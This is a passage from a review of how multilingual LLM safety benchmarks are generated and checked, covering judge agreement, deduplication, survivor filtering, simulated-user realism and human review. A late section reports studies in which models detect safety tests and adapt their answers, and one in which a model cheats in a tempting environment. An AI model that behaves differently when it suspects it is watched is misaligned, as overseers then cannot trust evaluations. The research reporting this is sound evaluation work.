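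The other fault was in a grammar check. When the researchers audited it in German, most of its flags were false, and its corrections sometimes introduced new errors. They removed the check and told the generating model to get the word endings right as it filled each template. This avoids the false alarms, but it also removes a check that might have caught grammatical mistakes the generator makes consistently. The audit covered only German, one of the collection's 60 languages.

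For harmless prompts, Neuwinger and colleagues replaced a harmful-or-harmless choice with four categories. A judge decides whether each candidate is safe to answer in full, deserves a partial answer, is still harmful, or is of poor quality. Only prompts in the first category count towards the over-refusal rate. The second category made up 3,682 of the 33,280 harmless prompts in the evaluation set, or 11%. Counting these prompts could have penalised a model for refusals that were not clearly wrong.

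In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) also have the checking model, called an inspector, repair the prompts it rejects. The inspector grades each generated prompt in their benchmark, DiagSafe, as high quality, acceptable or poor. A prompt is poor if it is incomplete, unlike anything a user would write, outside its category, or too broad or too easy to test a model. The inspector rewrites poor prompts and leaves acceptable ones unchanged, even if they have a flaw or two.

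Rewriting saves prompts that another system would delete, but the criteria conflict. Real people often ask short, blunt questions, and an inspector that treats easy questions as poor may rewrite them. The rewrite can also introduce errors, and Li and colleagues describe no second inspection.

For a harder part of DiagSafe, which hides harmful requests inside ordinary tasks, one model writes each prompt and another accepts it or sends it back with a reason. A common reason for rejection was that the writer had softened the request until nothing harmful remained. The writer gets three attempts:

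| Round | Prompts judged | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,737 | 991 | 57% |
| 2 | 746 | 474 | 64% |
| 3 | 272 | 101 | 37% |

In all, the judge accepted 90% of the prompts. Some of the later acceptances must reflect real improvements, since the writer had been told what was wrong. But repeated attempts also give a faulty prompt more chances to be accepted by mistake. If the judge wrongly accepts 10% of faulty prompts each time, and the revisions fix nothing, 27% of the faulty prompts will be accepted within three rounds. The overall acceptance rate doesn't distinguish prompts that improved from faulty ones accepted by chance. Li and colleagues did have experts read a sample afterwards, and the experts accepted 96.4% of it.

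### How far judges agree with people

To find out how good a judge is, researchers usually compare its labels with human ones. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which they agree, but two raters who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label, then

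$$\kappa = \frac{p - e}{1 - e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Choi and colleagues compared GPT-5.2, the main judge in XL-SafetyBench, with native speakers from seven countries. The judge and the humans agreed on 82.9% of 700 responses to harmful prompts (kappa 0.66) and on 87.6% of 350 responses to tests of cultural awareness (kappa 0.75). Both kappas imply that chance alone would have produced about 50% agreement. Each country had only one annotator for this comparison, so some of the roughly 120 disagreements on harmful prompts may be the annotator's mistakes.

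Kappa behaves oddly when nearly every item gets the same label, which is the normal situation in a quality check. Suppose two raters each approve 95 of 100 prompts and reject five, but never reject the same one:

| | Rater B approves | Rater B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A approves | 90 | 5 |
| Rater A rejects | 5 | 0 |

If two annotators each pass 95% of the prompts and agree on 90%, their kappa is slightly below zero, because chance alone would give 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% agreement. Choi and colleagues ran into this problem when pairs of native speakers checked whether candidate prompts were valid. More than 90% of the candidates passed with both annotators, so instead of kappa the researchers reported raw agreement, which ranged from 92.7% to 98.1%.

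The paper is right that lopsided labels are known to produce a very low kappa, but in the invented example the low value also reflects a real disagreement, because the two raters never marked the same prompt as faulty. Raw agreement can instead be misleadingly high. If 5% of prompts are faulty, a judge that approves everything will agree with a perfect reviewer 95% of the time and catch nothing. Neither measure gives the share of faulty prompts that an automatic check catches, which is more useful for deciding whether to trust it.

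Narrower questions seem to improve agreement. Li and colleagues had a model write a separate rubric for each prompt, listing the specific harms a response might contain and the exceptions. They compared three judges with the majority view of three experts on 236 responses.

| Judge | General safety instruction | Written rules for the hazard | Rubric for the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.5% | 82.6% | 89.4% |
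| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.2% | 84.8% | 90.3% |
| Hy3 | 87.3% | 86.9% | 95.3% |

The experts hadn't seen the rubrics, so the rubrics could not have biased them towards the judges' answers. The written rules for each hazard barely helped, and made two of the judges slightly worse. Applying the rules to the particular prompt in advance did help. This fits Neuwinger and colleagues' experience with separate yes-or-no questions. However, all these figures concern judging responses, and spotting a faulty prompt may be easier or harder.

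### Near-duplicates and giveaway words

To find repeats in a large set, a program turns each prompt into an embedding and measures the angle between pairs of embeddings. For embeddings a and b, the usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Two prompts with the same meaning should score close to 1. The program deletes one of any pair that scores above a threshold, which Zhu and colleagues set at 0.75 for SafetyFlow. They later used the same threshold to show that SafetyFlow's benchmark contains fewer duplicates than others, but a benchmark already filtered at that threshold will naturally do well on this comparison.

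Embeddings mostly capture what a text is about, so they can miss prompts with the same structure and different subjects. Consider these three questions:

- I'm a nurse and for a training course I need to know how to store insulin.
- I'm a chef and for a training course I need to know how to store oysters.
- I'm a farmer and for a training course I need to know how to store diesel.

Medicine, seafood and fuel are different enough subjects that all three prompts could pass the filter. A thousand such prompts would cover a thousand subjects but test only one way of asking. If a target model has learned to refuse prompts with that opening, it will look safe on every subject. A search for similar sentence structures would find the repetition, but Zhu and colleagues dropped that step to save time.

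The same gap can affect measures of variety. Neuwinger and colleagues report that the harmful slots in their templates received more than 2.8 million distinct fillers, about 70% of the total, and that no filler accounted for more than 1% of the harmful fillers in any language. These figures are good evidence that the generator didn't rely on a few phrases, but they don't measure variety in the sentences around the slots, which repeat by design.

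Repetition causes a different problem when the repeated pattern correlates with the label. Tasawong and colleagues point out that in generated safety data, harmless prompts are often phrased as questions and harmful ones as commands. A classifier trained on such data could score well by learning the form and ignoring the content.

Their remedy is to build a deliberately crude classifier and delete the prompts that it finds easy. It knows only which words a prompt contains and ignores their order. The weight of word v for label y is

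$$w_v = p(v,y)\,\log\frac{p(v,y)}{p(v)\,p(y)}$$

where p(v,y) is the share of prompts that contain the word and have the label, and p(v) and p(y) are the shares for the word and the label separately. Suppose half of 1,000 prompts are harmful and the word "give" appears in 100, of which 90 are harmful. Its weight for "harmful" is 0.09 × log(0.09/0.05), or about 0.053 with natural logarithms. If the word appeared equally often in both groups, its weight would be zero.

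The program builds this classifier, removes the 0.2% of prompts whose labels the classifier predicts most confidently, and repeats. This process cut the data from about a million samples per language to 870,000, which would take around 70 rounds. Safety classifiers trained on the smaller set did about as well as those trained on the full one, so the deleted samples apparently contributed little.

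This method needs more care when it is used to build a test set. Real harmful requests often contain telltale words, so deleting prompts that contain them makes the set less like what people type. The method may also raise the share of mislabelled prompts, because it deletes prompts whose vocabulary matches their label, and the vocabulary of a mislabelled prompt often fits the opposite label. If 50,000 of a million prompts were mislabelled and the method deleted none of them, the error rate would rise from 5% to 5.7%.

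### Keeping only the prompts that work

SafetyFlow's filtration agent keeps only prompts that draw an unsafe response from at least one of several models. When few prompts really work, this seemingly strict check can fill a benchmark with prompts that passed only because the judge mistook a safe response for an unsafe one.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidate prompts draw an unsafe response from a model, and that the judge detects 90% of the unsafe responses but also flags 5% of the safe ones as unsafe.

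| | Candidates | Kept by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Truly draw an unsafe response | 50 | 45 |
| Do not | 950 | 47.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 92.5 |

About 51% of the surviving prompts are there because the judge made a mistake. In general, if π is the share of candidates that truly work, d the judge's detection rate and f its false-alarm rate, the share of errors among the survivors is

$$\frac{(1-\pi)f}{\pi d + (1-\pi)f}$$

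With 300 working prompts instead of 50, the same judge would produce only 11% errors. So as models become safer and fewer prompts work, the filter gets less reliable even if the judge stays the same.

Testing each prompt on several models makes this worse. If there are three models and the mistakes are independent, a prompt that works on none of them has a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. About 135 of the 950 would then be kept, alongside at most 50 that work, so false alarms would make up at least 73% of the set.

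The effect of these wrongly kept prompts depends on the judge used in the finished benchmark. A different judge may correctly mark the responses to them as safe, in which case the prompts dilute the test, but a similar judge may repeat the false alarms and count them against the target model. Sending the prompts that pass the first judge to a second one can remove many of these errors. If the second judge had the same error rates but made its mistakes independently, about 6% of the remaining prompts would be errors. If it repeated half of the first judge's false alarms, the figure would be 37%.

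Even with a perfect judge, the filter changes what the score means. A model that fails on 50 of 1,000 candidate prompts has an unsafe rate of 5%, but on a test made only of those 50, its rate is 100%. The filtered set shows which prompts can make the model fail, but not how often it fails, because the filter removed the 950 prompts the model handled safely.

SafetyFlow's own numbers suggest how large this effect can be. Filtration cut the set from 69,436 prompts to 23,446 and widened the gap between the safest and least safe models from 12.7 percentage points to 33.4. Now suppose that neither of those models would have failed any of the deleted prompts. A gap of 33.4 points on the smaller set would then equal

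$$33.4 \times \frac{23{,}446}{69{,}436} \approx 11.3$$

points on the larger one, which is close to the measured 12.7. This is only a rough check, because Zhu and colleagues average their scores over seven hazard areas of different sizes. Still, most of the extra "discriminative power" may come from dividing by a smaller number.

Filtering can also change how models compare. Suppose models A and B each fail 50 of the 1,000 candidate prompts, with ten failures in common, so both have an unsafe rate of 5% on the full set. If developers keep only the prompts that A failed, A's unsafe rate rises to 100% and B's to 20%. A model related to A will probably share more of A's weaknesses than B does, and so have a higher unsafe rate than B on the filtered set.

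XL-SafetyBench has the same feature, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it may affect some models more than others. They kept attacks that had worked on GPT-4.1, GPT-5-nano or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer OpenAI and Google models then had average attack success rates between 43% and 59%, while Claude Opus 4.6, whose developer had no model in the filter, had 5.9%. The filter could explain part of that gap. It can't be the main influence on the results overall, however, because the developers of Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 had no models in the filter either, and both models had attack success rates above 90%.

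Neuwinger and colleagues select prompts by their content, whether or not any model fails them, which is one reason their tables can show attack success rates below 1%. Developers who want a harder set could keep a random sample of the prompts from before filtering and report scores on both sets. They could also exclude the models used for filtering, and closely related models, from the ranking.

### When generator and judge share a blind spot

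All these checks work best when the checking model has information that the writing model lacks, but often the same model does both jobs. In XL-SafetyBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash was one of two models that wrote the basic harmful requests, and it also scored them to decide which went forward to the native speakers. At the next stage, GPT-4.1 served as an attacker, as one of the models under attack and as the judge of whether the attack had worked. SEA-Guard tested its voting method on the same model that writes the prompts.

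A model acting as a judge may favour text it generated itself, as in earlier research cited by *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026). Gaps in knowledge shared by the generator and the judge are harder to notice. If a model doesn't recognise a local slur, it may use the word in a supposedly harmless prompt, and a related judge will confirm the label. More likely, the model will never write a prompt about that slur, and a judge that sees only finished prompts can't detect the omission.

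Neuwinger and colleagues used a Google model to write prompts and an OpenAI model to judge them. They also advise caution about the scores of GPT-OSS 20B, a target model from the same family as their judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives their precaution some support. It found that models from the same developer, or with the same architecture, are more likely to give the same wrong answer. But it also found that the errors of more accurate models overlap more, so choosing two strong models from different companies reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them.

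Adding more judges brings less than one might hope. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how often nine judge models were wrong on the same items. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the panel is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that comes to 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. In about half of the unanimous errors, the judges reported a contradiction that wasn't there, so they had a particular bias in common and were not just stumped by hard items. By the same formula, ten passes of a single model whose errors had a correlation of 0.8 would be worth only 1.2 votes.

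A different type of judge may not be independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which do the same marking faster and more cheaply. The two agreed with each other more than with the human labels, and the language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Shared training habits, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human raters could explain this, but the study could not separate these causes.

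The same pattern appears in XL-SafetyBench. On a subset of 500 responses to harmful prompts, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5 397B had a kappa of 0.84 with each other, but only 0.59 and 0.69 with the human annotators. Choi and colleagues take the agreement between judges as evidence that their findings don't depend on the choice of judge. That is reasonable, but two judges with the same bias would also agree. The researchers also flipped labels at random in 1,000 simulations to test the effect of judge errors, and the ranking of models hardly changed. They say this doesn't rule out systematic bias. Random errors affect all models similarly and partly cancel out, while a bias towards one style of answer would favour the same models every time.

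A program can find some errors without human labels by looking for contradictions, since a model that accepts both a statement and its opposite must be wrong about one of them. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* points out that a shared error leaves no contradiction if it is consistent. In the Songkran mistake, for example, a prompt gives Thailand the order of ceremonies used in Myanmar. Asking whether Thais bathe the Buddha images at the start, and then whether they do so at the end, would expose a model that says yes to both. But if two models had both learned Myanmar's order, each would give consistent answers that matched the other's, and the check would miss the error.

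## Whether generated prompts resemble those of real users

A generated prompt can have the right label, fit its category and duplicate no other prompt, and still be unlike anything real users type. Most research on this problem concerns ordinary chat and compares real users with simulated ones, which are language models told to play the user.

### Two senses of realism

"Realistic" can mean that a single prompt could pass as human-written, or that a set of prompts matches real users' prompts in its mix of intents, lengths, errors and moods.

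A set can meet the first standard and fail the second. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot about a noisy boiler, and a generator writes 100 messages on the same subject:

| Form of message | Real users | Generated set |
|---|---|---|
| A fragment ("boiler banging again") | 60 | 0 |
| One full sentence | 25 | 0 |
| A paragraph with the make, age and history | 15 | 100 |

Even if each generated paragraph is as convincing as the 15 real ones, the two mixes are far apart. A common measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the shares:

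$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|0.60-0| + |0.25-0| + |0.15-1|\right) = 0.85$$

The distance is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with nothing in common. This generated set contains no fragments, so testing with it would not reveal whether a target model misinterprets them.

Fucci, Bacciu and colleagues (2026), in *Wiki-Talkie*, similarly distinguish "population fidelity", where simulated people collectively behave like a real community, from fidelity to one particular person. They mainly measure population fidelity, partly because someone could use faithful copies of individuals to impersonate those people.

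### Single messages

In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared single real messages with generated ones. They took 1,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, hid the user's last message in each, and had GPT-5 write the most likely next message. A judge model, GPT-5 Mini, separately scored each real and generated message from 1 to 5 on brevity, informality and information pacing. A message scores high on pacing if it gives only the immediate need and low if it supplies every detail at once.

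In the 998 usable pairs, real messages averaged 4.07 and GPT-5's averaged 2.94. The gap was 1.56 points for pacing and about 0.9 for each of the other two qualities. The real message scored higher in 63.2% of pairs, so GPT-5's version scored at least as high in more than a third of them.

A model judge did this scoring, and the three qualities came from earlier research on how simulated users differ from real ones, so a gap was likely. Jeong and colleagues also had 30 people rate 200 requests written by a different model. Overall, their ratings correlated well with the judge's (0.80), but the correlation was weaker for informality (0.44). The judge gave that model's unaltered requests 1.02 for informality, while people gave them 2.18. The gaps in pacing and brevity are therefore better supported than the gap in informality.

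### The mix of behaviour

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) introduces realsim, a framework for comparing whole sets of conversations. The researchers selected 1,000 real dialogues on 16 subjects, summarised what each user wanted, and had seven simulated users pursue the same goals. They compared the real and simulated dialogues on eight dimensions: intent, feedback, emotion, personal details, knowledge, length, language and errors.

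Six of the simulators were ordinary models with either a generic persona ("a human user") or one tailored to the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes. The seventh, UserLM, is a model trained on real users' messages. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. The last four columns show the distance from real users on a scale where 0 means the same mix:

| Simulated user | Words | Intent | Feedback | Emotion | Personal details |
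|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, generic | 418 | 28.3 | 45.4 | 18.8 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, tailored | 524 | 29.6 | 45.3 | 18.7 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2, generic | 659 | 14.7 | 27.5 | 5.2 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2, tailored | 2,102 | 14.9 | 27.3 | 2.1 | 91.5 |
| Gemma 3, generic | 309 | 23.8 | 27.6 | 11.9 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 3, tailored | 412 | 23.2 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 89.0 |
| UserLM | 90 | 9.9 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 22.7 |

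The ordinary models praised the chatbot much more than real users did and disclosed more about themselves. They also made different requests. Real job applicants mostly asked the chatbot to write or edit a CV, while GPT-4o-mini tended to ask how to improve one. Liu and colleagues conclude that simulated users are easier to deal with, so tests that rely on them may overstate how well the chatbot performs. UserLM most closely resembled real users on most measures, but it was trained on data from WildChat, which also supplied some of the test dialogues.

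Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks, with 5,000 real conversations for each. A model described how the user behaved in every conversation, and a program sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters of similar behaviour. If P(c) is the share of real users in cluster c and Q(c) the share of simulated ones, the distance is

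$$\text{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c Q(c)\log\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

The first sum grows when the simulator misses behaviour that real users show, and the second when it invents behaviour that they rarely show.

The distance between two groups of real users with similar goals was 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The closest simulator on coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 0.246 from real users. The closest on writing was UserLM, at 0.411, again with the advantage of having trained on WildChat. Larger models were not reliably closer, and Llama 3.1 8B was closer than Llama 3.3 70B. On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the way people reject a solution and ask for another, but it missed their terse, commanding messages and added thanks, greetings and farewells.

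Individual simulated conversations were also easy to distinguish from real ones. A simple classifier given only the behaviour descriptions separated real from simulated users with 91% to nearly 100% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

### What personas improved

In realsim, tailored personas brought the emotion in the models' messages slightly closer to that of real users, most clearly for GPT-5.2. They barely changed intent or feedback, and they made all three models wordier and led them to include much more invented personal detail. GPT-5.2 with tailored personas averaged 7.01 messages per conversation, the same as real users, but used 14 times as many words.

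Fucci and colleagues found a similar problem in German, English, Spanish, French and Italian. Their data comes from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss changes to articles. They had four models write a real editor's next comment. Some instructions included a profile of the editor, with details such as gender and profession. Others included a summary of how the editor behaves in discussions, or 5 to 20 of the editor's past comments.

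Giving the models past comments worked best. Profiles generally made the text less similar to the real comment than giving no personal information, probably because the models included irrelevant details. Longer profiles did not consistently help, which suggests that the kind of information matters more than the amount. Under every method, the models wrote fewer negative comments than the editors did. Results differed little between the five languages, but all are European languages with plenty of training data, so a generator might do worse in Yoruba or Khmer.

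Descriptions can help when they cover how a person writes, rather than only details such as a job title and a home town. In another of Jeong and colleagues' experiments, a model played a struggling maths student, and its writing style scored 2.10 out of 5 for similarity to the real student's. Adding a profile of that student's writing, interaction style and knowledge raised the score to 3.26. PersonaFactory's style layer likewise describes how a person writes.

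Jeong and colleagues also tried to make the model more user-like by adjusting its internal activity as it wrote. Strong adjustment raised its writing's similarity to that of real users from 2.10 to 2.33, but its simulated students expressed doubt in 57% of messages, compared with 34% for real students. It also made individual profiles less distinct. Mehri and colleagues picked a simulator at random for each conversation. Combining Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 reduced the distance to real users from 0.246 to 0.226 on coding and from 0.466 to 0.459 on writing. Mixing two models that behave alike did not help.

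Even a prompt set with the right overall mix can become unrealistic once a conversation is under way. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined WildChat conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed a user's belief. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. A simulator running on a GPT-6 model pushed back after 27.1% of each. It mostly objected when the assistant was wrong, even if that meant arguing against the opinion it was supposed to hold. Showing it real replies lowered its rate to about 24%, still nearly the same for challenges and endorsements. Another GPT simulator and two Claude models showed a gap between challenges and endorsements closer to that of real users, though they pushed back too often overall.

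A model did the labelling here too, but the result is still a reason for caution about multi-turn red teaming, as in MM-ART, where a test depends on what the user does after a refusal.

### Choosing what to compare with

All these comparisons need a record of real behaviour, and for sensitive subjects it isn't obvious which record to use. *VERA-MH*, by Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), tests how chatbots respond to people who may be at risk of suicide. One model plays a user with one of 100 personas, and another judges the chatbot against a rubric written by clinicians.

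The early simulated users wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time, described their state of mind between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. Belli and colleagues added instructions on style and let the simulated users leave if the conversation no longer seemed useful, and many then left in apparent frustration.

Clinicians have rated the conversations for realism, but Belli and colleagues advise caution about the ratings. Clinicians may be most familiar with therapy sessions, and people are usually more direct with a chatbot than with a therapist. A simulated patient who opens up slowly might therefore seem realistic to a clinician but be unlike most chatbot users. Chatbot logs would be a better reference. Belli and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure that 1.2 million people a week express suicidal intent or plans to ChatGPT, so relevant logs exist, but outside researchers can't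 use them freely.

It is also hard to check whether generated harmful requests resemble real ones, because few records of people asking for dangerous help are public. Liu and colleagues used the part of WildChat that excludes toxic conversations, Mehri and colleagues studied coding and writing, and the Wikipedia conversations were between editors.

The findings about style probably carry over to red-teaming prompts, because wordiness, politeness and a habit of explaining everything at once seem to come from how models write, and the same models write red-teaming prompts. The findings about content are less certain to carry over. Someone planning a fraud has a reason to hide personal details or to invent a long, respectable excuse, so a backstory that would look artificial in a question about a boiler might be quite typical in a request for help with fraud.

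### When a model recognises the test

Unrealistic prompts can also change how the target model behaves. OpenAI has said its newer models often detect when they are being tested and may then give the answers evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), which summarises a December report in The Decoder.

Suppose a model answers harmful test prompts unsafely 10% of the time when it doesn't detect the test and 2% of the time when it does. If it detects 60% of the prompts in a set as tests, the attack success rate will be 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2% = 5.2%. If more natural wording cut detection to 20%, the rate would rise to 8.4% for the same model and requests.

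The ability to recognise safety tests seems to be spreading among models. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American ones within a few months. Neo Research found this ability in models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. The ability can also grow during training. Apollo Research found that the rate at which a model's output described a scenario as looking like an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% over one OpenAI training run, as 钟 (2026) reported in the Chinese trade press.

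*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. The tests involved long tasks in which an agent ran into a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, which complicates the idea that models simply behave better when watched. The gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged what the test was for. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a false purpose lowered the rate.

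In a later experiment, a single sentence had a larger effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated 34% of the time. With an added line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and the comparison used one environment. The added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result may fit Hsu and Arnesen's finding about purpose.

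Most of this evidence concerns agents on long tasks, where inconsistent data, tools that respond oddly and many other clues can reveal a test. A single prompt offers fewer clues. None of these experiments measured whether rewriting a red-teaming prompt in a more human style makes a model less likely to recognise it as a test. A blunt request for something dangerous may look like a test even if it is worded naturally.

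### Whether a test has to be typical

Some developers deliberately build tests that don't match ordinary use. In VERA-MH, clinicians gave 30% of the personas a high risk of suicide, 30% a medium risk, 30% a low risk and 10% none. If one real conversation in 1,000 involved such a risk, a test of 200 conversations with a realistic mix would have an 82% chance of including no such conversation. The 200 conversations that VERA-MH recommends include 180 with some risk. Belli and colleagues also argue that finding out how a chatbot fails can be more useful than a score, because developers can then fix the failure.

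Paglieri and colleagues' case for including rare users supports the same approach. Their argument can be extended to strange prompts. If a strange prompt draws dangerous instructions from a model, the model can produce them, and the prompt's oddness won't deter an attacker.

These are good arguments against requiring a typical mix, but weaker ones for accepting implausible individual prompts. VERA-MH's developers chose an unusual mix of users and still worked to make each one sound like a person, because a chatbot's response to a polite, fully explained crisis is a poor guide to its response to a vague one. Artificial prompts can also conceal failures if the model recognises them as tests. Plausibility matters less in a search for technical attacks, because an attacker may well send text that no ordinary user would write.

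The mix of prompts also matters when developers report a rate. A reader could easily mistake AILuminate's 0.1% threshold for the risk in everyday use. Reweighting a score to estimate that risk requires knowing how often real users send each kind of request, and for harmful requests that information is mostly in companies' private logs.

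## What human reviewers find and how large a sample they need

Native speakers can catch faults that a generator and its judge model share, such as a misplaced custom or a sentence that nobody would type. How many they catch depends on how much they read. Here are examples from light to full review:

| Level of review | Example | What people read |
|---|---|---|
| None | SafetyFlow | No finished prompts during its four-day run |
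| A sample | SEA-Guard | 100 samples for each of 32 reviewers, from about 870,000 per language |
| A sample | MSafeTemp | 440 prompts in 11 of its 60 languages |
| Every choice at set stages | XL-SafetyBench | All shortlisted local harms, harmful requests and cultural scenarios |
| Every line | BanglaSafe | All 570 generated prompts |

Reviewing a sample can show roughly how many prompts in a set are faulty, but nearly all of the faulty prompts will stay in the set. If 8% of 200,000 prompts are faulty, a reviewer who reads 300 will find about 24 of the 16,000 faulty ones.

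### An average that hid a failing language

To check SEA-Guard's training data, Tasawong and colleagues hired 32 graduate students who grew up in the countries concerned. The students first passed a test of their English and understanding of safety texts. They rated 79.51% of the samples as good. Another 12.25% had correct labels but borderline writing, and 8.24% were poor in both writing and labelling.

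Samples with borderline writing do little harm in training data, but a test set needs natural wording, so test set developers might also count these samples as defects. That would raise the defect rate to 20.5%.

Most of the poor samples were in Burmese, where the text sometimes switched between Burmese, Thai and English and ended up with the wrong label. Tasawong and colleagues don't give a separate rate for Burmese, but it can be estimated from the number of reviewers per language. Four of the 32 reviewers covered Burmese, so they did about 400 of the 3,200 reviews. Reviewers found a poor sample in about 264 reviews. If "most" means more than half, at least 133 of those were in Burmese, or about a third of the Burmese reviews.

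| Share of poor samples that were Burmese | Burmese defect rate | Average in the other six languages |
|---|---|---|
| Just over half | 33% | 4.7% |
| Three quarters | 50% | 2.4% |
| All | 66% | 0% |

The overall figure of 8.24% therefore doesn't describe any one language well. It also depends on how many reviewers the researchers hired for each language. If ten of the 32 reviewers had been Burmese instead of four, the overall defect rate would have been nearly 14%, based on the rates in the table's first row.

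Human review was also limited in other languages. Indonesian had ten reviewers, but Thai and Filipino had two each, and the list includes nobody for English. The Thai reviewers read at most 200 of the 870,000 samples in that language. Tasawong and colleagues don't say whether reviewers of the same language read different samples. If all four Burmese reviewers read the same 100, the estimate for Burmese is based on only those 100.

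### Harmless labels did worse than harmful ones

Neuwinger and colleagues prepared a review form for each of MSafeTemp's 60 languages, with 20 prompts labelled harmful and 20 labelled harmless. They invited native or fluent speakers with professional experience in areas such as AI safety or content moderation. They received 15 completed forms in 11 languages, which gave 600 judgments of 440 different prompts.

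| Label on the prompt | Judged correct | Judged wrong | Unsure | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 91.0% | 3.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Harmless | 65.3% | 19.0% | 12.3% | 3.3% |

Reviewers often objected that a softened or fictional version of a harmful request still asked for something harmful. They rejected only 19.0% of the labels outright, so the 65.3% figure doesn't mean that the other third were wrong.

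The average again combines very different rates. Reviewers endorsed 158 of the 160 labels on the four English and German forms. Half of those 160 labels were "harmless", and subtracting them from the total leaves an endorsement rate of only 53% or 54% for harmless labels in the other nine languages.

The prompts may be worse in those languages, or the English and German reviewers may have been more lenient. The choice of reviewer can make a large difference. Two people reviewed the same 40 Ukrainian prompts, and the published counts are possible only if one endorsed all 40 labels and the other endorsed 27. With only one of these reviewers, the study would have found either no disputed labels or 13.

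The form may have encouraged agreement, because it showed each label and asked whether it was correct. Islam and colleagues avoided this when they tested BanglaSafe's judge model. Their reviewers saw only a prompt and a response, and chose a label themselves.

Prompts that deserve only a partial answer don't count towards the over-refusal rate, but Neuwinger and colleagues don't say whether the reviewers' harmless prompts included any. If the share was 11%, as in the evaluation set, such prompts would account for about 33 of the 300 judgments on harmless prompts. Even if reviewers withheld approval in all 33, they also withheld it in 71 of the other 267, or 27%. At that share, partial-answer prompts can't explain most of the disputes.

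Reviewers were happier with the writing, rating the prompts an average of 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.46 for cultural fit, although Greek scored only 3.38 and 3.23. But ten of the 11 languages reviewed are European, and the other is Chinese. Nobody returned a form for Yoruba, Amharic or Zulu, where the generating model is probably weaker and a human check would be more informative.

### What closer review adds

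In XL-SafetyBench, two native speakers per country worked independently, and either could reject a candidate. This rule catches more faulty candidates than a single reviewer would, but it also rejects more sound ones. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent and each spots 70% of the faulty candidates, together they catch 91%. If each wrongly rejects 3% of the sound candidates, together they reject about 6%.

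The two reviewers agreed less on ratings from 1 to 5 than on yes-or-no questions about validity. Choi and colleagues measured agreement on the ratings with a weighted kappa, which counts a two-point disagreement four times as much as a one-point disagreement. Kappa was 0.50 for how offensive a cultural violation would be and 0.49 for how specific a harm was to the country. Two people from the same country can agree that a taboo exists but disagree about how much it matters. Choi and colleagues averaged the two reviewers' rankings to choose the final items.

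Fixed quotas let some weak items through. For example, reviewers had to choose three items for every type of harm, usually from four candidates, even if none was very good. Of the 1,500 chosen harmful requests, 35 received a rating of 1 or 2 from at least one reviewer, as did 31 of the 1,000 cultural scenarios. Letting reviewers choose fewer items would have avoided this.

The reviewers' last recorded task for the harmful prompts was to choose these 1,500 requests. An automated attacker then made 4,500 disguised versions of them. The published guidelines describe no human check of these versions, so possibly nobody confirmed that they kept the original meaning. In the later test of the judge model, the reviewers' worksheet showed the original request and the response, but not the disguised prompt.

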